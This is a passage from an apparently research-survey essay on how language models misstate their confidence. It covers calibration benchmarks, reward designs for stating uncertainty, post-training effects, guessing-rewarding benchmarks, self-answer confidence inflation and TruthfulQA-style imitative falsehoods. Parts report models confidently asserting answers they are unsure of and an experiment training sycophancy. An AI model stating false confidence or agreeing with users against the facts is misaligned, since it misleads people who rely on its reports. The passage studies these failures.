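| Model | Right answers (%) | Calibration error (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
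| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

The sum of a model's accuracy and calibration error is roughly its average stated confidence if the model is about equally overconfident in every group, and higher than that average if the overconfidence is uneven. The sums for the stronger models are not much lower than for Llama 4 Maverick, so most of the fall in calibration error could come from better answers, with little change in stated confidence. On Scale's board in November 2026, the leader had 54.8% right and an error of 39, which sum to 94. But the second-place model had 46.5% right and an error of 20, the lowest on the board, so its average stated confidence was at most about 67%.

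HLE probably overstates the problem somewhat. Question writers could only submit questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the exam, so this would affect about 5% of all questions, far too few to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points.

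A model can have a low calibration error and still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that HLE's measure covers only the probability estimates a model gives after it answers. A model that invented an answer to every question and then stated 5% confidence in each could score well.

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, though OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had. Anthropic does mention, in its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, "a surprising number of cases" in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Scale's leaderboard gives an accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

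### What a 50-point error means for a user

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states 90% confidence in each. If that confidence were accurate, 90 answers would be right and 10 wrong. With a calibration error of 50 points, 40 are right and 60 wrong, which is six times as many errors as the user has reason to expect.

The gap matters most when someone acts on the number. Suppose a user gains 1 unit by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, so acting is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 80%. If the model reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, the user gains an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 units per answer. If it is right only 40% of the time, the user follows the same sensible rule and loses an average of 2 units per answer (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2).

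Rescaling every 90% to 40% would rightly stop the user from acting on these answers, but it would not show which 40 are right. Some current models come close to giving every answer the same score. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100% range. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely, and *ConfidenceBench* found a spread of stated values for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the models in the audit, which came from six laboratories, answers stated at 90–100% were routinely right far less often than that.

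Sometimes the ranking is wrong as well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, sending the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have meant choosing the wrong ones to check. The test covers only this narrow task.

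### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to state a confidence *p* after its reasoning. Training samples several responses to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated at 90% costs 0.81, and one stated at 30% costs only 0.09. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

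*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²,

which is highest when *p* = *q*. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right, and it earns more if that chance is higher.

Training lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, from 0.383 to 0.049. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8% would produce a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model learned to separate some right answers from wrong ones.

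Guo and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into assertive errors, with confidence above 0.5, and hedged errors, with confidence of 0.5 or less.

| Share of wrong answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 92.4% | 34.9% |
| Hedged | 7.6% | 65.1% |
| Strongly assertive (confidence above 0.7) | 88.6% | 3.9% |

They call the assertive errors "epistemic" and the hedged ones "aleatoric", but epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty usually means uncertainty from ambiguity in the question. A model that hedges on a birthday it never learned is missing knowledge, so the table does not show that training changed what the model lacks.

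The exact shares are also uncertain. The paper defines the categories by stated confidence, but then says a language model sorted the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated confidence. A separate comparison puts 3.2% of wrong answers above 0.5 after training, while the table gives 34.9%. Using the more cautious 34.9%, and with about 64% of answers wrong, about 22 in every 100 answers would still be assertive errors, compared with about 60 before training.

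That comparison also tested simpler remedies. Asking the untrained model the P(True) question cut the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to 39.7% but hardly changed the calibration error (0.357 to 0.340). Rescaling the confidence values halved the calibration error, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed above 0.5. Training on examples of suitable confidence values reduced that share to under 9% but lowered accuracy by two or three points.

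Guo and colleagues trained another version to write a marker word during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its average reward is 7*q* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*q* with it, so (ignoring a penalty for repeating the marker) it should use the marker when *q* is below 57%. Training raised the share of wrong answers with the marker from 38.0% to 58.7% across six datasets, leaving 41% unmarked. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this may be better formatting, since the untrained model ended only 59% of its responses with a readable answer line.

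### Training a model to know when to ask for help

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. This is close to P(IK), but the model states a yes-or-no decision in text instead of giving a probability. To label each training question, the researchers had the original model attempt it five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, and a multiple-choice science question counted as solvable if at least three were.

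Training a model to predict its own abilities can severely damage them. When Yang and colleagues trained models on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the labels no longer described them accurately. The researchers therefore tested each trained model's decisions against its new abilities. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, models kept about 101% of their original performance in mathematics and 102% in science.

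Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1 on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80. Macro F1 averages how well the model identifies solvable and unsolvable problems, and a perfect score is 1. Judging solvability from five sampled answers scored 0.78 using agreement and 0.75 using semantic entropy. The trained model reached a similar score without attempting the problems, using about 151 tokens per question.

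The experiment also shows why matching the overall success rate is not enough. A version trained on explanations written by a stronger model chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, so it would have done better by attempting everything. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of decisions were correct.

The label "solvable" is generous, because it covers mathematics problems that the model gets right only once in five attempts. The model is expected to handle these problems alone, though a user who takes a single answer would get a wrong one four times in five.

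### Is stated confidence only a learned style?

A sceptic can say that the stated number is just more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. People who write "I am 95% sure" are usually arguing for a claim, so a model would learn to use the phrase whether or not its own answer is reliable.

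The numbers from untrained models fit this objection fairly well. Many models state high confidence on almost everything. In *ConfidenceBench*, several also stated 25% confidence on questions nobody could answer without being there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date. They guessed right much more than 25% of the time, so they seem to have used the figure because it is the conventional number for a guess among four options.

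A model that states its confidence poorly may still have better information about whether its answer is right. In the 2022 experiments, the P(IK) score rose when a trivia question came with a relevant passage or a word problem came with a useful hint, though the training had used only questions without these additions. A fixed manner of speaking would not produce that change. Guo and colleagues report that, before confidence training, their model stated a high number for right and wrong answers alike. The training changed the model's internal activations very little and mostly affected the token for the number itself. They conclude that the model already had a weak internal signal of reliability, which training taught it to express.

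It is less clear what this signal represents. The model might estimate its own chance of success, or it might only recognize which questions are hard for everyone. Guo and colleagues tested on datasets of very different difficulty. Without a search step, the untrained model got 54.8% of TriviaQA right but only 5.6% of MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. A model could be well calibrated across the whole test just by telling the two kinds of question apart. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using two about equally capable models trained on different text. Each was only slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. So models appear to have some knowledge of their own abilities, though general difficulty may account for much of what a P(IK) score predicts.

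## What does post-training do to calibration?

Much of the overconfidence described so far seems to arise during post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. A base model only predicts how a text continues. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Reinforcement learning or preference optimization then makes responses more likely if they earn a reward or if raters prefer them.

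OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is an early and often-cited example of calibration getting worse after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched poorly. The comparison measured only calibration, so it doesn't show whether the model still gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

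### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining, which produces the base model, minimizes cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1.

Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on some set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. If we change the favourite's probability to *q* and scale the other answers to fill the remaining 1 − *q*, the average loss per question is

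L(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*) + a constant.

Without the constant, the loss is 0.696 at *q* = 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at *q* = 0.6. The overconfident model's loss is therefore 0.023 nats per question above the minimum, and the model could avoid this by lowering its confidence to 60% whenever it is 70%. Pretraining tends to find simple corrections like this because they reduce the loss.

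Kalai and colleagues give a general version of the argument. Take any group of texts that the model rates as likely, multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss is

slope = (probability the model gives the group) − (share of the training text in the group).

In the example above, the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the slope is not zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues apply this at only one probability threshold, so their condition is weaker than full calibration.

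A calibrated base model still makes errors, such as the invented birthdays described earlier. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the questions include facts a language model could not have learned, a model that never errs cannot be calibrated in their sense.

Training with cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee calibration either. Image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident because their developers keep training them for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

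### From tokens to meanings

The loss applies to tokens, but users care about answers, which a model can word in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues studied calibration over meanings. They sample many answers to a question and group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the largest group has 70% of the samples, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

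It isn't obvious why training on tokens should produce this. To lower its confidence in "Paris" from 70% to 60%, a model has to reduce the probability of every wording that means Paris. Since it writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting at the first token, which it can only do if it already has information about how often it will end up at each meaning.

A base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to be able to identify the correct answer.

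Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in their argument. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated over a grouping of answers exactly when no correction of its confidence levels, such as changing 70% to 60%, can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused, and that these corrections are easy to learn when the model can predict the spread of its own answers. They prove weaker claims related to both assumptions.

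They drew three predictions from the theory and tested them in more than 650 experiments, using models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2). For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Case | Prediction | Result |
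|---|---|---|
| Base model, answers in a phrase or a sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, including models with under 1 billion parameters |
| Post-trained model | May not be calibrated, because reward training does not minimize cross-entropy | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | May not be calibrated, because the model cannot predict its answer before working it out | Poorly calibrated on mathematics |

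Reasoning did not always cause overconfidence. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. On the school problems of GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

To test the condition, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of the model's final answers without any reasoning. The closer the add-on came to the true distribution, the better calibrated the model was. This supports the theory, but the test covers one model family and one set of problems, and it shows only a correlation.

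Semantic calibration helps with error detection because it makes consistent errors rare. If a calibrated model gives the same answer 95% of the time on each of 100 questions, only about 5 of those answers are wrong. If post-training makes the model overconfident, so that only 75 are right, it repeats a wrong answer on 25 questions. Overconfidence by this measure is therefore the same as making frequent consistent errors.

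But calibration is an average over a set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues say that a base model could well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because the benchmark's questions about misconceptions are not typical of the training text. A base model could be well calibrated on trivia and still repeat a myth in every sample.

### Which step does the damage?

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimizes cross-entropy and DPO does not.

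Results for Olmo 2, an open model, are less clear-cut. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three scores to measure the model's calibration error on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training.

| Score | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
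| Semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Tan and colleagues conclude from token probabilities that every stage of post-training harms calibration, including supervised fine-tuning. But calibration improved after fine-tuning when measured with stated confidence or semantic entropy, so the damage depends on how we measure confidence. Stated confidence may have improved because the later versions are better at following the instruction to give a probability. The semantic entropy results are harder to interpret, because rescaling entropy to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a probability.

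The two studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning, perhaps partly because they measure different things. A model's wording can become more predictable without its answers becoming more consistent in meaning, which raises token probabilities but not the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Cross-entropy also favours calibration only on text like the training text, and the example conversations used in fine-tuning differ from trivia questions.

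The overall effect of post-training is clearer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. It tested each post-trained model with both a plain text prompt and the chat format, which marks user and assistant messages.

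| Model | Calibration error, base (points) | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8 → 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0 → 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5 → 58.1 |
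| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0 → 74.5 |

The average calibration error rose from 6.2 to 22.0 points after post-training, even though every model became more accurate. The chat format accounts for less than 3 points of the increase, so most of it comes from the training itself. The smaller Gemma model's error was much higher than average, at 42.1 points. It was right 58.1% of the time, so it would have had an error of 41.9 points if it had given every answer a probability of 100%. It must therefore have given nearly every answer a probability close to 100%.

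The post-trained models were also worse calibrated when asked directly for their confidence. When asked to give a percentage for each of the four options, the base models had an average calibration error of 39 points, and the post-trained models in the chat format had an average error of 61. A model that states 100% for every option would have an error of 75, because three of the four options are always wrong.

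### Why reward produces overconfidence

Training that rewards right answers doesn't favour calibration the way cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means a model does best on average by giving each answer its true probability. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one lacks this property.

Suppose the evidence available to a model supports three answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under cross-entropy, the model does best by assigning them exactly these probabilities. But if it earns a point for each right answer, sampling in these proportions earns 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 points on average, while always giving the first answer earns 0.40. The reward therefore favours always giving the first answer, even though it is wrong 60% of the time. After such training, the model repeats the same error across samples, so they no longer show the disagreement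 that would have revealed the problem.

Real training may stop well short of this extreme, and its rewards are often more complicated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two related findings. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in reinforcement learning, which predict what human raters will like, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates probability on one answer and neglects alternatives that may be right.

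### Grading that pays for guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains hallucinations.

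They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. A wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer would earn 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0. If the chance of being right is *q*, the average score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model with a 40% chance of being right would lose 5 points on average by answering, while under ordinary grading it gains 0.4.

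This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they are overconfident. Under ordinary grading, a model could guess every time and still state 40% confidence, because the stated confidence doesn't affect its score. The paper supports its case with an analysis of incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but it doesn't compare models trained under different grading rules. It also notes that post-training reduces some errors that base models repeat from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

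### Trust in one's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the effect mentioned earlier, that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of its four answer options and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

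| Way of asking | Average rise in confidence when the answer appears as the model's own (points) | Rise for GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The first column of results averages the six open models. The researchers also summed each model's confidence over the four options, which should total 100% because only one option can be right. Depending on how the models were asked, the sum averaged 135% to 243% across the models when the answers came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

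The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since otherwise it would have given a different one. But the models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so the assistant label alone was enough to raise confidence.

A simple partial remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. On average, this improved calibration for all three ways of asking, on MMLU, school mathematics, TruthfulQA and open-ended questions. The gain varied a lot between models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, it was 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The remedy doesn't change the model, so any confidence that comes from other causes remains.

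### Rewarding agreement with the user

Raters may prefer responses that agree with them, and training on their preferences can make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic also damages its calibration. The study trained Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language.

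Calibration error barely changed on 1,000 MMLU questions. It was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct trivia answers, and 0.103 after sycophantic training. The difference after sycophantic training was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

The experiment might have missed a real effect for three reasons. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that the training was too short to overcome this resistance. He also calls the starting model a base model in some places and attributes its resistance to instruction tuning in others, so the comparison may not start from an untuned model. Finally, the test questions contained no user opinion to agree with, so a model that had learned to agree with users could have shown no change on this test.

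The "calibration collapse" in the title is therefore a hypothesis, and this experiment gives it little support. The evidence on a model's own answers points the other way. If agreement with the user were the main influence on confidence, models would be more confident in answers that came from the user, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite.

### Why rescaling cannot find the errors

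If post-training only inflates confidence, the simplest repair is to replace each confidence score *c* with *g*(*c*), where *g* is an increasing function that maps, for example, 99% to 70%. As with score B earlier, this leaves the AUROC unchanged. *g* preserves the order of the scores, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer has the same outcome as before. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the converse point that a model keeps its AUROC if it inflates all its confidence scores equally.

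A confident error therefore remains after this repair. In the earlier example, one wrong answer scored 0.99 and the best right answer scored 0.90. Squaring all the scores gives 0.98 and 0.81, so the wrong answer still ranks first. A system that answers a fixed share of questions, starting with those where it is most confident, will answer the same questions and make the same errors as before.

Temperature scaling, a common repair, applies a temperature to the probabilities of the answer options, as in sampling. This never changes which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. With two options it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, but with more than two it can change that ranking. For example, one question might have option probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and another 0.52, 0.48 and almost nothing on the rest. At T = 2, the first question's top probability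 falls to 0.47 and the second's only to 0.51, so the second now ranks higher. The AUROC may rise or fall a little as a result, but this is a side effect, because T is chosen to correct the size of the scores.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Fitting a temperature normally requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as a reference instead. It compares the base and post-trained models layer by layer. When the two chose the same answer, their predictions at the intermediate layers were similar, and only the post-trained model's final confidence was higher. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at some intermediate layer.

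Dual-Align searches for a single temperature that meets two aims. The first, matching the base model's final probabilities, counts more when the base and post-trained models process a question similarly. The second, matching how steadily the base model's score for its answer develops over the later layers, counts more when their processing diverges. The table gives the calibration error on MMLU.

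| Model | No correction (%) | Dual-Align (%) | Temperature fitted on marked answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Dual-Align does almost as well as a temperature fitted on marked answers, so the base model can largely replace the marking. But it still produces one temperature per model, leaves every answer unchanged, and has the limits of temperature scaling described above.

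Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, can in principle do more. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model then reads the question and the answer and gives a probability to each token. The confidence is the average of these probabilities:

confidence = (1/*T*) × Σₜ P_base(token *t* | question, earlier tokens of the answer),

where *T* is now the number of tokens in the answer. Because this is a new score from a different model, it can reorder answers and could raise or lower the AUROC. A cheaper version uses a linear map, trained without marked answers, to convert the post-trained model's last-layer activations into estimates of the base model's, so there is no need to run the base model for each answer.

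Across five question sets and three post-trained models, BaseCal reduced calibration error by an average of 43% compared with the best alternatives that need no labeled answers. On TriviaQA, the error for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.173 to 0.031. But on Natural Questions and SQuAD, the error was between 0.21 and 0.32 for the three models, so the base model's probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

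Tan and colleagues also show that when a system answers only above a confidence threshold, the version of BaseCal that needs less compute gives higher accuracy than the model's own token probabilities at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. This doesn't establish that BaseCal ranks answers better. It generally lowers inflated scores, so fewer answers pass a given threshold, and accuracy among them would rise even if the order of the answers had not changed. A fair test would compare accuracy when both methods answer the same share of questions.

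BaseCal's Brier scores on TriviaQA, which reflect both calibration and discrimination, suggest that using the base model's probabilities did not improve the ranking of answers much. BaseCal scored 0.172, 0.179 and 0.195 on the three models, while fitting a temperature to the post-trained models' own probabilities, using marked answers, gave 0.170, 0.185 and 0.194. If the base model had ranked the answers much better, BaseCal's scores should have been clearly lower. But BaseCal needs no marked answers, and the version that takes less computation stayed calibrated on unfamiliar question sets, where the fitted temperature did much worse.

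Both methods need access to the base model to set up the correction, which rules out most commercial chatbots. A base model also has the same gaps and false beliefs from pretraining as the chatbot built from it. If it learned a myth from its training text, it will probably give a high probability to an answer that repeats it.

### Does post-training damage the ranking too?

These studies judge post-training by its effect on calibration, and their main results don't include AUROC for the same model before and after post-training. The Brier score rose for all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but it would rise if either calibration or discrimination got worse.

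Post-trained models keep some ability to rank their answers by how likely they are to be correct. In the *Nature* paper, semantic entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.79 on chat models. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a study by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh whose title states that chat models' probabilities "are miscalibrated but still predict correctness" on multiple-choice questions.

The experiment on models' own answers is more worrying because the rise in confidence was not uniform. It was clearest for some wrong answers that got confidence near 0 when they came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Right answers that already had high confidence had little room to rise, so the gap between right and wrong answers must have narrowed for some questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation overall between confidence in right and wrong answers. That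 suggests some loss of discrimination when a model judges its own answers, although the paper doesn't measure it directly.

Even if post-training preserves the ranking exactly, a method that samples answers can still lose information. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of two questions, and gives its main answer 95% of the time on one and 80% on the other. If post-training sharpens these probabilities as much as halving the temperature would, they become 99.7% and 94.1%. The order is the same, so the AUROC computed from exact probabilities would not change. With ten samples, though, the chance that all ten agree, making the model look perfectly certain, rises from 60% to 97% on the first question and from 11% to 55% on the second. It would take 37 samples to bring the second question's chance back down to 11%. If training has pushed the probability of the main answer to practically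 100%, no practical number of samples will reveal the alternative.

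## Why does a model sometimes give the same wrong answer every time?

Post-training can make a model give its most likely answer almost every time, so if that answer is wrong, the error repeats. Research points to three reasons the most likely answer may be wrong. The training text may contain the falsehood. The prompt may lead the model to a wrong answer, even though it answers the same question correctly under another prompt. Or, in a longer response, the model may write something false early on and then stay consistent with it.

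Rewording the question can help show whether the model learned a falsehood from text or made an error that depends on the prompt. Only the second should disappear when the wording changes.

### Falsehoods learned from text

A model can give a false answer because it didn't learn its training text well enough or because the text itself is wrong. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) give an arithmetic example of the first cause, in which GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. They call an error with the second cause an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely under the distribution of the training text. If people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts text accurately will write it too.

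Larger models fit their training text better, so they should make fewer arithmetic errors but repeat more imitative falsehoods.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. Models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers judged whether each answer asserted anything false. The largest GPT-3 did best, giving 58% truthful answers with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A human participant with internet access reached 94%. Within each family of models, the larger ones generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, from an open family similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

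Lin and colleagues also tested whether larger models did worse because the questions' odd form confused them. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, so the form was not the problem. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the average scores, and the largest models still did worse than smaller ones.

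These tests link the errors to the content of the questions, but the link to the training text is an inference. Lin and colleagues did not look for the documents behind particular false answers, and they concede that other weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out. An unchanged average also doesn't show that a model gave the same false answer to both versions of a question.

The design of the benchmark limits what its scores can show:

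- The researchers tested many of their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it answered correctly in every sample. They produced 437 of the 817 questions this way, which lowers that model's score by construction. But GPT-Neo/J showed a similar size trend without any such filtering.
- "No comment" counts as truthful, so a small model can score well by writing empty sentences. A multiple-choice version avoids this by measuring how much probability a model gives to the true options. Larger models did worse there too, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.
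- Two outside reviewers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the reviewers made some of the mistakes.
- A wrong answer on the benchmark need not be a consistent error. The main test took one answer per question, and the filter kept questions that GPT-3 got wrong only some of the time.

The finding that larger models do worse dates from 2021 and mostly concerns models trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning and better prompts to help more than increasing size alone. Soon afterwards, models including InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained further on human feedback) and WebGPT (which searches the web) did better on the benchmark but stayed far below the human score. Later scores are harder to interpret because the questions and answers are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. A model could learn the right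 answers to these 817 questions and still repeat other myths.

### How one-sided does the text have to be?

A model won't repeat a myth every time just because the myth is common in its training text. A calibrated base model gives an answer about as often as its training text does. Suppose a question has only two answers, the myth and the truth, and the model gives each exactly as often as the text does. The table shows the chance that ten samples all repeat the myth. The last column assumes that post-training sharpens the probabilities as much as halving the temperature would.

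| Share of the text that repeats the myth | Ten samples all repeat it, base model | Ten samples all repeat it, after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 19% |
| 90% | 35% | 88% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

If 70% of the text on a subject repeats a myth, a model's samples would usually disagree, so a score based on sampling could flag the error. At 99%, the samples would show almost no disagreement even before post-training. A detector is therefore most likely to miss falsehoods that few texts contradict. At 90%, sharpening during post-training turns an error that resampling would usually expose into one that it would usually miss.

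The same reasoning applies to facts that change. If a country replaced its prime minister a month before the training text ends, almost every document that names the prime minister will name the old one. The model would give the outdated answer nearly every time, even though it learned the text correctly.

These figures show how one-sided text can produce consistent errors, but not how many consistent errors arise this way. To find out, researchers would have to trace repeated false answers back to the training documents and count how many of those documents state the truth.

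### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer, setting aside errors that come from learned falsehoods. For each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they showed the model three worked examples and collected six answers, one at temperature zero and five sampled at 0.5. They counted a question as known only if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly.

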